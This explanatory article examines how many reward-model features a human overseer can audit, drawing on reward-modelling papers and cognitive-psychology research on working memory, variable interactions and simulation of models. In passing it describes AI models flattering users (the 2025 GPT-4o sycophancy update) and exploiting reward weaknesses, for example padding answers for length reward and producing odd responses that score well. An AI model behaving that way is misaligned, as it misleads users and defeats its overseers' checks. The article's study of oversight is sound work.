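# How many reward features a human overseer can audit

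## Reward features and what it means to audit them

A reward model gives a numerical score to an AI system's output or behaviour. Developers use these scores to train the system, making the kind of output that scores highly more likely. Training therefore passes faults in the scoring on to the system. For example, if long answers score higher than they deserve, the system learns to write long answers.

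In an audit, a person checks whether a reward model rewards what it should. This is possible, at least in principle, when the model's score can be broken down into reward features. A reward feature is a measurable property of an output or situation that raises or lowers the score, such as the length of an answer or whether its facts are correct. A person can check a handful of features by hand, but nobody will read through the sixty-five thousand that some reward models now have. The limit lies somewhere between those figures and depends on the features, how the model combines them, and what the person is supposed to find out.

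OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a combination of changes made a model more sycophantic, meaning more prone to flatter and agree with users. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and one of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had launched the update because its standard evaluations looked good, although some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. It began to withdraw the update three days after the launch.

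### From comparisons to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how the reward model fits into language model training. Developers first train the language model to predict text, then fine-tune it on good answers written by people or other models. Next they show annotators two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better, because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. They use these comparisons to train the reward model. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the language model to get higher scores from the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version. Without the penalty, the language model may learn to exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

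The step from comparisons to scores rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If response A has the score rA and response B the score rB, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

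The formula depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding ten points to every response to a prompt leaves each probability unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine what the absolute scores should be. A score of 6.1 is therefore neither high nor low by itself, and an auditor can only judge whether the gap between two responses' scores is right.

### The score as a weighted sum

The simplest way to build a score out of features is to add them up:

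R = w·φ = w1φ1 + w2φ2 + … + wnφn

Each φ is the value of one feature on the response, and each w is the weight that multiplies that value. Their product is the feature's contribution, the amount it adds to the response's score.

Many ordinary reward models already end in such a sum. As Liu and colleagues explain, the network turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers (4,096 in a language model such as LLaMA 7B), and a final layer can multiply each number by a weight and add the results. But the numbers have no names, so a person can't tell from the weights what the model rewards.

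*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a weighted sum of features that people can read. A feature here is any number determined by a prompt and a response together. Mu and colleagues use probabilities, with a language model estimating how likely the response is to, for example, apologise, refuse or pass judgement on the user. The reward uses 18, 20 or 23 features, depending on whether the prompt calls for help or for one of two kinds of refusal, and fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. This sum is added to the score of an ordinary reward model, so an auditor who approves every weight has approved only part of the reward.

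Recent work still writes the reward as a weighted sum. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) compute it from a rubric, a list of criteria in plain language, with one weighted score per criterion. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives every prompt its own criteria and weights, and scores each criterion yes or no. Each list is easy to read, but an auditor has a new one to read for every prompt. The paper also tries a variant in which a language model receives the whole rubric and returns a single number, which leaves an auditor no sum to check.

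An invented reward model with five features can illustrate what an audit involves. A user states a mistaken belief while asking a question. Response A is correct, short and polite, and does not agree with the user. Response B is wrong, long and polite, and agrees with the user.

| Reward feature | Weight | Value for A | Contribution to A | Value for B | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
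| Answers the question | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Facts correct | 3.0 | 1 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Length, in hundreds of words | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Agrees with the user | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Polite | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| **Score** | | | **6.1** | | **5.5** |

A scores 0.6 higher than B, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 65% chance that a person prefers A. If B grows from 600 to 800 words without becoming more accurate, its score rises to 6.3 and it wins. The two scores are equal when B is 750 words long, so a system in training that exceeded that length would receive more reward for a padded false answer than for a short true one.

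Weights like these can be learned from honest annotations. When the score is a weighted sum, fitting it to comparisons amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' feature values. A and B differ in correctness, length and agreement, so an annotator's choice between them carries information about those three weights and none about the other two. If annotators tend to pick longer answers because longer answers are usually more thorough, length gets a positive weight of its own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives this explanation for why models trained on preferences favor longer answers. It suggests a similar explanation for flattery, since annotators may have chosen flattering answers more often.

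Real reward models only partly match the invented example. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on questions with known answers. The oldest favoured wordy answers, as the invented one does. Several newer ones penalised wordiness so heavily that a concise wrong answer could outscore a long correct one. All five were also biased towards agreeing with the user. On questions that a reward model got right when the user offered no opinion, a wrong suggestion from the user led it to favour the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

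An auditor may have to read models of different forms, including weighted sums, decision trees, rule sets and neural networks. The form determines whether the model can contain an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The weighted sum above has none, because a hundred words add 0.4 whether they are true or false. A decision tree could give points for length only when the facts are correct, and B would then score 3.1 at any length. That is a better reward, but the auditor can no longer judge the length weight without looking at a second feature. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed, as hypotheses to test experimentally, that the number of units in an explanation, their form and their interactions might each affect how well people cope with it.

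### Five tasks inside one audit

"Can a person audit this reward model?" runs together several jobs that need different skills.

Simulation is predicting what the model will output for a given input. Here, the auditor works out from the weights that B at 800 words will score 6.3. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish this forward version from a counterfactual one, in which the person finds a change to the input that would change the result, such as cutting B below 750 words. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) adds a verification task, in which people check whether an output is consistent with the explanation they were given. The model determines the right answer in all three tasks, so the auditor can do them with arithmetic, without judging whether B is a good response.

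Error detection is noticing that a particular output is wrong, in this case that a false answer has beaten a true one. Checking the arithmetic does not help, because someone who recomputes 6.3 and 6.1 confirms only the sums and may well look no further. This example is also easier than real cases, because the table correctly records a zero for B's facts. If the grader had wrongly entered a one, B would score 9.3 and nothing in the table would look odd. Graders do make such mistakes. When Mu and colleagues checked theirs against 518 hand-labelled responses, the largest judged about 94% of the statements correctly and the smallest 44%.

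Experimental evidence supports keeping these two tasks separate. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) showed lay people the same model of apartment prices in different presentations, in experiments with 3,800 participants overall. People simulated the model best when it had few features and they could see its weights, but seeing the weights made them worse at catching its serious mistakes. Apartment-price models are very different from reward models, so applying this result to reward models is an inference.

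Debugging is finding which part of the model or its training data causes the errors. At 800 words, B leads A by 0.2. Compared with A, B gains 2.4 from length and 0.8 from agreement but loses 3.0 on facts. Politeness adds the same to both, so removing it wouldn't change the outcome. Length contributes more to B's lead than agreement does, but setting the agreement weight to zero would also make A win again, as would raising the weight on facts above 3.2. This one bad comparison is consistent with too much weight on length, too much on agreement, or too little on facts, so an auditor needs further pairs to choose among these diagnoses.

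In a table like this one, a feature's contribution is exactly its effect on the score, but inside a neural network the two can differ. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the insides of reward models, splits a score into the amount each internal component adds along the weights of the final layer. In tests on two reward models, with about 695 pairs of responses for each, these amounts did not predict the components' causal effects; the average rank correlations were −0.26 and −0.03. The components were pieces of the network, not named features, but the result is a reason not to read a list of contributions as a list of causes.

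An auditor can judge whether a weight is acceptable without seeing a faulty output. Given "agrees with the user, 0.8", the auditor decides whether agreement should be rewarded. Research on explanations has a similar task, called "forbidden features", which *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) lists separately from both kinds of simulation. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a feature as spurious if the true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and all the other features are known. By that definition, length is spurious in the example if extra words don't improve an answer already known to be correct. Agreement is harder to classify, since agreeing is right when the user is right. Fein and colleagues tried to remove it from their reward models with a simple linear correction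 and found that they could not reduce agreement with wrong users without making the models worse in other ways, such as agreeing less with users who were right.

An auditor also cannot safely judge weights one at a time. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a length penalty added to the reward. The responses got shorter, as intended, but they also became more confident in tone and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, although multiple-choice accuracy held. Runs without the penalty showed no such shift. The paper also proves that no score computed on a fixed set of audit examples can distinguish a real repair from one that has moved the problem to another feature. To distinguish them, someone has to look at what the system does after training on the altered reward.

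The remaining task is to notice that a needed feature is missing. The five-feature model has no row for overconfidence, so two responses with the same five values get the same score even if one admits doubt and the other presents a guess as certain. Studying the table won't reveal this, so the auditor has to get the idea from elsewhere. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the underlying condition incompleteness and give safety as an example, since nobody can list every scenario in which a system may fail. OpenAI's review in 2025 had a gap of this kind, with no pre-launch evaluation that tracked sycophancy. Tests of people's understanding tend to leave this task out. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) proposes four ways to measure how well someone understands a reward function. In one, the person picks the features in use from a longer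 list, but none of the four tests whether the person can identify a needed feature that is missing.

### Three ways to count features

Sanneman and Shah measure the complexity of a linear reward function by its number of features. That number can mean the size of the dictionary, which is the full list of features a method can use; the number of features with a non-zero weight; or the number of active features, which are those with a non-zero value on the response being scored. Suppose the developers of the invented model had also measured whether a response uses bullet points, given this feature a weight of zero, and found no bullet points in A or B. The dictionary would then hold six features, five would have non-zero weights, and four would be active on each response.

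The distinction matters little with six features, but it does matter with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) builds one into a reward model and computes the score as a weighted sum of its features. The dictionary is 16 times as long as the list of numbers that describes the model's internal state, and the number of active features is 3/64 of that list's length. A model with 4,096 such numbers would therefore have 65,536 features in its dictionary, with 192 active on any one response. Each feature has its own weight, and no training step sets weights to zero, so the number of features with nonzero weights may be close to the full 65,536. However, some features are hardly ever active, and a smaller number end up with a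 readable description.

The number of features an overseer must examine depends on the task. To simulate one score, the overseer needs only the active features, because inactive features add nothing to it. To judge whether the weights are acceptable, the overseer must review every feature that has a weight. To find missing features, the overseer must start from the whole dictionary, because a feature may be in it but have no weight.

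The number of active features can mislead even for a single response. Response B's false facts appear in its score as a zero, so a display of its active features would show that it answers the question, runs long, agrees and is polite, but would omit the error that should have disqualified it. An overseer would see the missing three points only by comparing B with A. A comparison therefore needs every feature that is active on either response. That means all five features in the example, and between 192 and 384 in the model of Zhang and colleagues, depending on how much the two sets overlap.

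## How many variables people can weigh at once

Psychologists estimate that a person can hold about four separate things in mind at once and relate about four variables to one another, so nobody can consider 192 features together. These estimates come from experiments on memory and on reading graphs, not on reward models, so applying them to an audit is an inference. They also restrict an auditor less than they first seem to, because an auditor can do much of the work one feature at a time.

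### From seven items to four chunks

The best-known figure is seven, from George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). Miller reviewed three kinds of task in which people seemed to reach a limit at about that number: sorting single tones or lines into categories, repeating a list of words or digits in order, and seeing at a glance how many objects are in a group. He thought the agreement between the three was probably a coincidence. Cowan (2015), in *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect*, suggests that Miller's more important contribution was the idea of a chunk, a group of items that a person remembers as a single unit. For example, someone who recognises the abbreviations in FBICIAUSA can remember three chunks instead of nine separate letters.

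*The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2000) defines a chunk as a set of concepts with strong links to each other and much weaker links to the other chunks the person is using. Chunks make the limit of short-term memory hard to measure, since an experimenter can't easily see how someone has grouped a list. Cowan therefore collected experiments designed to keep people from grouping the items. In some, participants repeated a single word over and over, which stopped them from rehearsing the list silently. The limit was three to five chunks, averaging about four.

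Rehearsal may account for much of the gap between seven and four. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes two studies by Chen and Cowan. When participants could rehearse, the limit was about eight words or six chunks, depending on how strictly the experimenters scored the order. When they couldn't, they recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was one word or a well-learned pair. In an email that Cowan quotes, Miller recalled knowing in 1954 that people could keep track of only about four items in a running list, and guessed that the usual seven came from combining the rehearsed start of a list with an echo of its end.

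Researchers still disagree about what is limited in working memory. Some think it is a fixed number of places, others a resource that people can spread thinly over many items. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* says the definition and measurement of this resource are debated. The working figure is still three to five items, and the British Psychological Society's *The value of a simple theory of working memory* repeats it in an account of a November 2024 meeting.

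Cowan's limit of four chunks applies to familiar items, because people may store a nonsense word as several syllables, each taking up room in memory. "Polite" is probably one chunk for any auditor, but "hedged claims next to a number in the closing paragraph" may be three or four until the auditor has worked with it for a while. Cowan also leaves out experiments in which the display stays visible while people answer, since they can look again to refresh their memory. An auditor normally has the table of features on the screen, so the limit of four doesn't apply to the number of rows they can use.

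### When the variables depend on one another

A different limit appears even when people can see all the information. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, asked participants to interpret statistical interactions shown as graphs. The journal's press release, *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), describes the set-up. The participants were 30 academics who were used to reading such data. Each problem paired a set of bar graphs with an incomplete verbal description of an interaction between two to five fictitious variables, and participants completed the description to match the graphs. The researchers timed each solution, and participants then stated how confident they were in it.

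Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions. On five-way interactions, participants did no better than chance. Their confidence also fell as the problems got harder, and some said they had lost track. Halford and colleagues concluded that a structure of four variables is at the limit of what people can process.

Interactions are hard to weigh because they are differences between effects. In the invented reward model's weighted sum, another hundred words add as much to a false answer as to a true one, so the difference between the two effects is zero. If those words add their 0.4 points only when the facts are correct, the difference is 0.4, and that difference is a two-way interaction. If the user must also have asked for detail, the two-way interaction is 0.4 for users who did and zero for everyone else, and the difference between those two figures is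 a three-way interaction. Each further variable adds another layer of differences. If every variable has two values, each one also doubles the number of cases, from four for a two-way interaction to 32 for a five-way interaction.

Interactions are hard to split into smaller problems, which is how people usually deal with a hard problem. An auditor might set the user's request aside and first work out how length and correctness combine. If half of the users want detail, a hundred more words add 0.2 to a correct answer on average. But some correct answers gain 0.4 and the rest gain nothing, so the average is wrong for every one of them. Halford and colleagues chose interactions because all the variables have to be considered together, so the number of variables directly determines the difficulty. Using fictitious variables also kept participants from falling back on groupings they already knew.

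That last choice may make the limit look stricter than it would be in an audit. Auditors know what correctness and length are, and someone who has reviewed many answers might treat "true and on topic" as one thing. *Planning Following Stroke*, which applies Halford's theory to patients' planning, calls this conceptual chunking and gives velocity as an example. Velocity relates distance to time, but a driver can read it as one number on a dial. However, the dial alone doesn't show how the speed would change with the distance or the time. Similarly, an auditor who reads a single "helpfulness" score in place of correctness and relevance can't see which of the two failed. Researchers have also put ready-made groupings like these, called cognitive chunks, into rule sets and tested whether people could still predict the output.

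The experiment tested only 30 participants on one kind of problem, so the limit may not be exactly four variables. The failure at five is harder to dismiss, because the participants read such graphs as part of their work. Halford also warned, in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), that workers whose task exceeds their capacity may give up, or may simplify the task by leaving out some variables and so make the wrong decision. An auditor might be tempted to simplify by reading a model full of interactions as if it were a weighted sum.

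### Checking a list and checking its combinations

When the score is a true weighted sum, the limit of four variables matters little because the auditor can check one term at a time. The auditor multiplies each weight by its value and adds the result to a running total, which is the only number to carry forward. A sum of a hundred terms takes twenty times as long to check as a sum of five, but no single step is harder.

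Judging the weights takes slightly more, because a weight means little on its own. Whether 0.4 points per hundred words is too much depends on what else the model rewards. If correct facts earn 3.0 points, 750 extra words make up for a false answer, and an auditor can decide whether that is acceptable by thinking about two features. The auditor also doesn't have to compare every pair of features. Comparing each of the other features with correctness determines all the remaining exchange rates, so a hundred features need 99 comparisons.

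Interactions remove this shortcut. If any two features may interact, the auditor has to consider each pair separately. Each of K features can pair with K − 1 others, and counting this way includes every pair twice, so the number of possible pairs is

K(K − 1)/2

The same reasoning gives K(K − 1)(K − 2)/6 for groups of three, and the numbers grow faster still for groups of four.

| Features | Possible pairs | Possible groups of three | Possible groups of four |
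|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 4,845 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 3,921,225 |

Going from 5 features to 100 multiplies the number of weights by 20 and the number of pairs by 495, from 10 to 4,950. At one minute per pair, checking them all would take more than 80 hours. The sparse-autoencoder reward model of Zhang and colleagues has 192 features active on one response, which form 18,336 pairs. Its full dictionary of 65,536 features forms about 2.1 billion.

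These are counts of what a model could contain, and how many of them an auditor has to check depends on the model's form. Zhang and colleagues compute the score as a weighted sum, so their features don't interact in that last step. A decision tree or rule set may contain interactions, but the auditor can see which features appear together in a branch or rule. If a developer builds a sum of 20 features and adds three stated pairs, the auditor has 23 items to check and can ignore the other 187 pairs. An ordinary neural network comes with no such list, so the large numbers in the table become a real problem.

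Even when the reward is a weighted sum, checking it term by term covers only the formula. This can't reveal side effects of training, such as the shift in tone that followed Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty.

### What people do with more information

Auditors sometimes judge a score as a whole instead of checking it term by term. For example, an auditor might read a response, look over its twenty feature values and decide that the score "seems about right", which means combining the values in their head. The closest research is on experts who make predictions from many cues, or pieces of relevant information.

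Its most famous example comes from horse racing. In *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, a talk to a finance research group in May 1973, Paul Slovic described a study that was still under way. Big Al's blog post *Study of Horse Handicappers* (2020) reprints the relevant part of the talk. Eight expert handicappers, who predict race results, received a list of 88 variables from horses' past-performance charts. Each picked the 5 variables they would most want, then the 10, the 20 and the 40. They then ranked the horses in past races using each amount of information.

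On average, accuracy was as good with five variables as with 10, 20 or 40. Slovic pointed out that individual results differed. With more information, three handicappers became less accurate, two became more accurate and three stayed about the same. All eight became more confident. They also became less consistent. When they judged the same race a second time, their rankings often changed. With more information, they changed their choice of winner more often, more places in the ranking changed, and the changes were larger.

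An unfinished study of eight people can't establish much by itself. The design also made the extra variables less likely to improve accuracy, since each handicapper got their preferred variables first. If the sixth to fortieth variables mostly repeated the first five, accuracy would stay flat even for someone who used all forty perfectly. But the handicappers also became less consistent, which wouldn't happen to someone using the information perfectly, so some of the extra information probably did interfere with their judgements.

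Later experiments support the result on confidence. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which people's confidence rose more than their accuracy as they received more information. In one of them, college football experts were asked to predict the outcomes of games (described in The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate*, 2011). Tsai and colleagues suggest that people don't allow for their limited ability to use the information. In a betting experiment in *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), fans who knew the teams' names earned less money than those who didn't, but still believed the names had helped.

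More information does help in some settings. *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* reports three studies in which people who collected more information did better at estimation and prediction. Those participants had some control over how much they gathered, though, and the paper adds the condition that the information must predict the outcome. An auditor facing a long, fixed list of features is in a situation closer to that of the handicappers.

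For an audit, the handicappers' confidence is more worrying than the result of Halford's experiment. The academics in that experiment could tell that they were lost when they faced a five-way interaction, whereas the handicappers felt surer with eight times as many variables as they started with. If the same holds for auditors, adding features to a display could make them more willing to approve a reward model without making them better at judging it, and their confidence would not alert them to the problem. Inconsistency would be easier to detect, because a reviewer can judge the same responses twice, some days apart, and count the verdicts that change.

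Psychologists also found that people can get around their weakness in combining cues by leaving that step to a formula. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reports that linear models, which are weighted sums, predict outcomes better than human judges do when both the cues and the outcome can be put into numbers. Even linear models with random weights did better than the judges. This favours an audit in which a person decides how much each feature should count and a computer calculates the total.

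The exact weights in a reward matter because a system in training responds to them, unlike the outcomes in the problems Dawes studied, which didn't change in response to the formula. Even a weight on length that is slightly too high can lead to padded answers.

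## Predicting a model's output by hand

A person can check a weighted sum one term at a time but may still make arithmetic mistakes. Experiments on simulation, in which people work out a model's output for a given input, show how often people make mistakes and how this varies with the model's form. They also suggest that difficulty depends more on the number of steps a person must perform than on the number of features in the model. None of the experiments used a reward model, so applying their results to reward models is an inference.

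### Trees, sums and small networks

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) compared three kinds of model in a study of 1,000 people recruited online. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. The models took two, three or five numbers as input and answered yes or no. The numbers had no meaning, so participants couldn't rely on subject knowledge. Participants first worked out the model's answer for one input. They then answered a what-if question about what the model's answer would be if one of the numbers changed, and were given no space to redo the calculation.

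A logistic regression calculates a weighted sum, puts it through the same formula that the Bradley–Terry model applies to a difference in scores, and answers yes if the result is at least 0.5. The weighted sum makes it the closest of the three forms to the invented reward model. For the regression, participants received a worksheet with one line per feature. They multiplied each value by its weight, added up the results and put the total into the formula, which they could type into a search engine. The worksheet for the network repeated the multiplying and adding for every node. The tree was a flow chart, and participants only had to compare a number with a threshold at each branch point.

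Slack and colleagues balanced the cases so that guessing or always answering that the change made no difference would be right half the time. They analysed 930 participants, excluding those who failed a simple addition question or said they hadn't fully tried.

| Model form | Simulation correct | What-if question correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
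| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Small neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

If everyone guessed, about 465 people would answer each question correctly, and about 230 would answer both correctly. Participants did best with trees on both questions. They simulated logistic regressions slightly more accurately than networks, but the difference was not statistically significant. They did no better than chance on the what-if question for networks.

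Guessing accounts for many of the correct answers. If a share s of participants worked out the right answer and everyone else guessed, the share of correct answers would be s + (1 − s)/2, so s is twice the share of correct answers minus one. This gives 54% for trees, 27% for logistic regressions and 20% for networks. The share who got every step right may be lower still, since someone who made a small error in a sum could easily land on the correct side of 0.5.

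Only about a quarter of people could work through a weighted sum of two to five terms, mainly because the worksheets required hard arithmetic, such as −85 times −2.42. A computer would do that arithmetic in an audit, so the low success rate may not carry over. The trees in this experiment needed no arithmetic, so their advantage may be weak evidence about which form is easier to understand.

People could simulate trees even though trees can also contain interactions. Someone following a single path makes one comparison at a time, so the four-variable limit doesn't apply. It could matter if an auditor wanted to know how a tree treats long answers in general, because the auditor would have to compare many paths.

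Participants spent much less time on the what-if questions than on simulation. Slack and colleagues take this as a sign that people reasoned from their first answer instead of running the whole model again. That shortcut suits a weighted sum, where changing one number changes one term. In a network, the same change can alter the value of every node, which may be why participants ended up guessing.

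### Counting steps instead of features

Slack and colleagues wanted a measure of effort that would work for any model form, so they counted the operations a computer performs when it runs the model on a particular input. One of their examples is a tree with two inputs, a and b. When a is −80 and b is 200, the path to the answer passes five branch points. At each one, the computer looks up a value, checks whether it has reached the end of the path and makes a comparison, which comes to three operations. At the end of the path it does one more look-up and one more check. The total is

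5 × 3 + 2 = 17

When a is −64 and b is 115, the path through the same tree passes ten branch points, so the total is 10 × 3 + 2 = 32. The model has two features in both cases, but one answer takes nearly twice as much work as the other.

Different types of model with the same number of features can also require different amounts of calculation. With two inputs, the worksheet for a logistic regression has two multiplications, while the network's has 18 because each node in one layer feeds every node in the next.

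Participants took longer on every task as the operation count rose, and some spent more than half an hour simulating a network. Accuracy also fell as the count rose for trees, but it showed no clear trend for logistic regressions and networks, which may be because of the experiment's design. The count for a tree depends on the input, so the trees supplied a wide range of counts. A logistic regression needs the same number of operations for every input of a given length, and the experiment had only three lengths. Slack and colleagues also suspect that some participants never understood the worksheets, which would obscure any trend.

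Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, and Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than 100 operations. The researchers didn't test trees or logistic regressions of that size, so the cause could be the number of operations or something specific to networks.

Another experiment supports counting the steps on the path to an answer. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) put 98 questions about decision trees to 69 people, some of them experts in data mining. They varied the number of end points in the tree, the number of branches at each split, and how far down the tree a person had to go to answer. This depth mattered most, so a large tree can be easy to simulate if the answer lies near the top.

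This could mislead someone auditing a reward model in the form of a tree. If typical responses follow short paths, the auditor will simulate them quickly and correctly, and may conclude that the whole model is easy to read. The long paths, where people make more mistakes, might apply only to unusual responses, but a system in training can learn to produce those responses if they score well.

The data also stop at five features. Slack and colleagues planned to include inputs of ten numbers but lowered the maximum because pilot participants took too long, so the experiment didn't measure how accurately people simulate a ten-feature sum. The rule-based rewards of Mu and colleagues have about twice that many features.

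### Longer rule sets and new concepts

Isaac Lage, Emily Chen and colleagues studied rule sets in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. Each line of a rule set gives a condition and its result. Participants used the rules to recommend food or medicine to aliens, a setting that kept them from relying on what they already knew. For example, one rule might be to recommend grains to an alien who is calm when the weather is sunny.

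The rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines and 1, 3 or 5 cognitive chunks, which are new concepts made by combining several conditions. For example, a rule set for rewards might define a "careful answer" as one that cites a source or admits doubt, and then give points to careful answers that are also short. Some of the alien rule sets defined a concept on its own line and used its name elsewhere, while others spelled out the conditions each time.

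Each additional concept added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, and each additional line added about one second. Going from one concept to five therefore added about 24 seconds, and going from two lines to ten added about nine. After correction for the number of statistical tests, the effect of concepts was significant for both food and medicine, but the effect of lines was significant for only one of them. Repeating the same condition in more lines made no significant difference.

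Part of the gap between concepts and lines comes from how the researchers built the questions. Participants needed every concept to reach the answer but could skim lines that didn't apply, so, as with the trees, they spent their time on the parts they had to use. An auditor simulating one score might pass quickly over a long list of inactive features but take much longer on a few features defined in terms of other features.

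Naming the concepts slowed people by about 8 seconds for food and 13 for medicine, though Lage and colleagues had expected names to help. They suggest that the separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan, since a reader has to find the definition and then return to the line that uses it. They did not test whether people get faster once a concept is familiar. Each question was about a different alien, whereas an auditor might use the same definition of a careful answer hundreds of times.

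None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. This doesn't show that people read ten rules as reliably as two, because the analysis covered only 367 of the 900 people recruited. Almost all the others had failed to get a full set of three practice questions right in two attempts. The researchers excluded them mainly to remove people who were rushing for the payment, but this also removed anyone who found the task too difficult.

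The instructions also made it less likely that harder rule sets would reduce accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people could slow down on harder rule sets. In pilot studies that asked for quick answers or set a time limit, accuracy was much lower. They expect that time limits would turn the differences in speed into differences in accuracy.

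Trained auditors are probably more like the 367 people who passed the practice questions than the 533 the researchers excluded. The experiment suggests that a moderately longer rule set would slow such auditors down before it made them less accurate, if they have enough time. A review with a fixed deadline would be more like the pilot studies.

Counterfactual questions, which asked whether a change to one condition would alter the verdict on a recommendation, were harder for people than simulation. In the experiment on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer on these questions and got more of them wrong. An auditor often needs to answer this kind of question, such as whether extra words would make the reward model prefer a false answer.

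*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report from the same team, covered only how people verify a given answer. It compared 2, 6 and 10 lines, and again new concepts and extra lines slowed people down more than repeated conditions did.

The same logic can also be easier or harder to use depending on its layout. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared four layouts: decision tables, which list combinations of conditions with their results; binary trees; ordinary if-then rules; and oblique rules, whose conditions can each involve a weighted sum of several features. People answered faster, more accurately and more confidently with tables than with any other layout, and voted tables the easiest to use.

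According to Piltaver and colleagues, the participants were business students who had never used any of these layouts. They classified cases, checked statements against a model and judged whether two models were equivalent. The successful tables were "single-hit", meaning exactly one entry applied to each case, so a reader could stop at the first match.

Tables may lose that advantage as features are added. A table that lists every combination of five yes-or-no features has 32 entries, and one for ten features has 1,024. Merging entries with the same result shortens the table only if the model ignores some features in many cases. Tables therefore look most useful for a small part of a reward model, such as a few features that interact.

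### Predicting an algorithm without seeing it

Participants in all of these experiments could see the model, but Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) kept it hidden in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*. They recruited 1,250 people in the United States and assigned about 50 to each of 25 algorithms that ranked political posts from Twitter/X. Participants studied a ranked feed for at least a minute and practised on ten pairs of posts, with feedback. They then predicted which post would rank higher in 30 more pairs. Guessing would again be right half the time.

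Popowski and colleagues proposed that people can predict an algorithm if, and only if, it meets three conditions:

- It is available, meaning that the concept behind it readily comes to mind.
- It is compact, meaning that people can think of it as a single concept.
- It is aligned, meaning that people's own judgements of the concept agree with the algorithm's. This is a narrower meaning than "alignment" usually has in discussions of AI.

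Average accuracy was 85% for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% for the rest. The lowest accuracy for any algorithm in the first group was 79.6%, and the highest in the second was 61.6%. Meeting only one or two of the conditions didn't significantly improve accuracy.

These results suggest that counting a model's parts is a poor way to judge how understandable it is. Participants could predict a ranking by writing quality, scored by the large language model GPT-4o, and a ranking by toxicity, scored by another neural network. They did little better than chance on a ranking by the number of first-person pronouns, which has one feature and needs only counting. Popowski and colleagues see no obvious number of features at which an algorithm becomes too complicated to understand.

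The number of features can matter when they don't form a single idea. One algorithm ranked posts by (likes − 20 × retweets) / views. Participants could see all three numbers on every post but couldn't predict the ranking well. But when likes, views and retweets rise and fall together, people may treat them as a single quality, "engagement". If the same applies to reward models, a reward based on five features that express one familiar quality could be easier to predict than a reward based on two that combine in an odd way.

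Compactness is hard to test fairly because Popowski and colleagues decided for themselves which algorithms were compact. In an earlier version of the experiment, participants did significantly better than chance on a ranking by likes divided by views, which should have been unpredictable under the theory. The researchers traced this to other features that happened to give similar rankings. In a follow-up, they chose posts without those correlations, and accuracy fell. They left this algorithm out of the final experiment, partly because it was unclear whether a combination of two features counted as compact.

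The pairs were also easy, because each contained one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth. A reward model often has to choose between two fairly good responses, and people would probably find those choices harder to predict.

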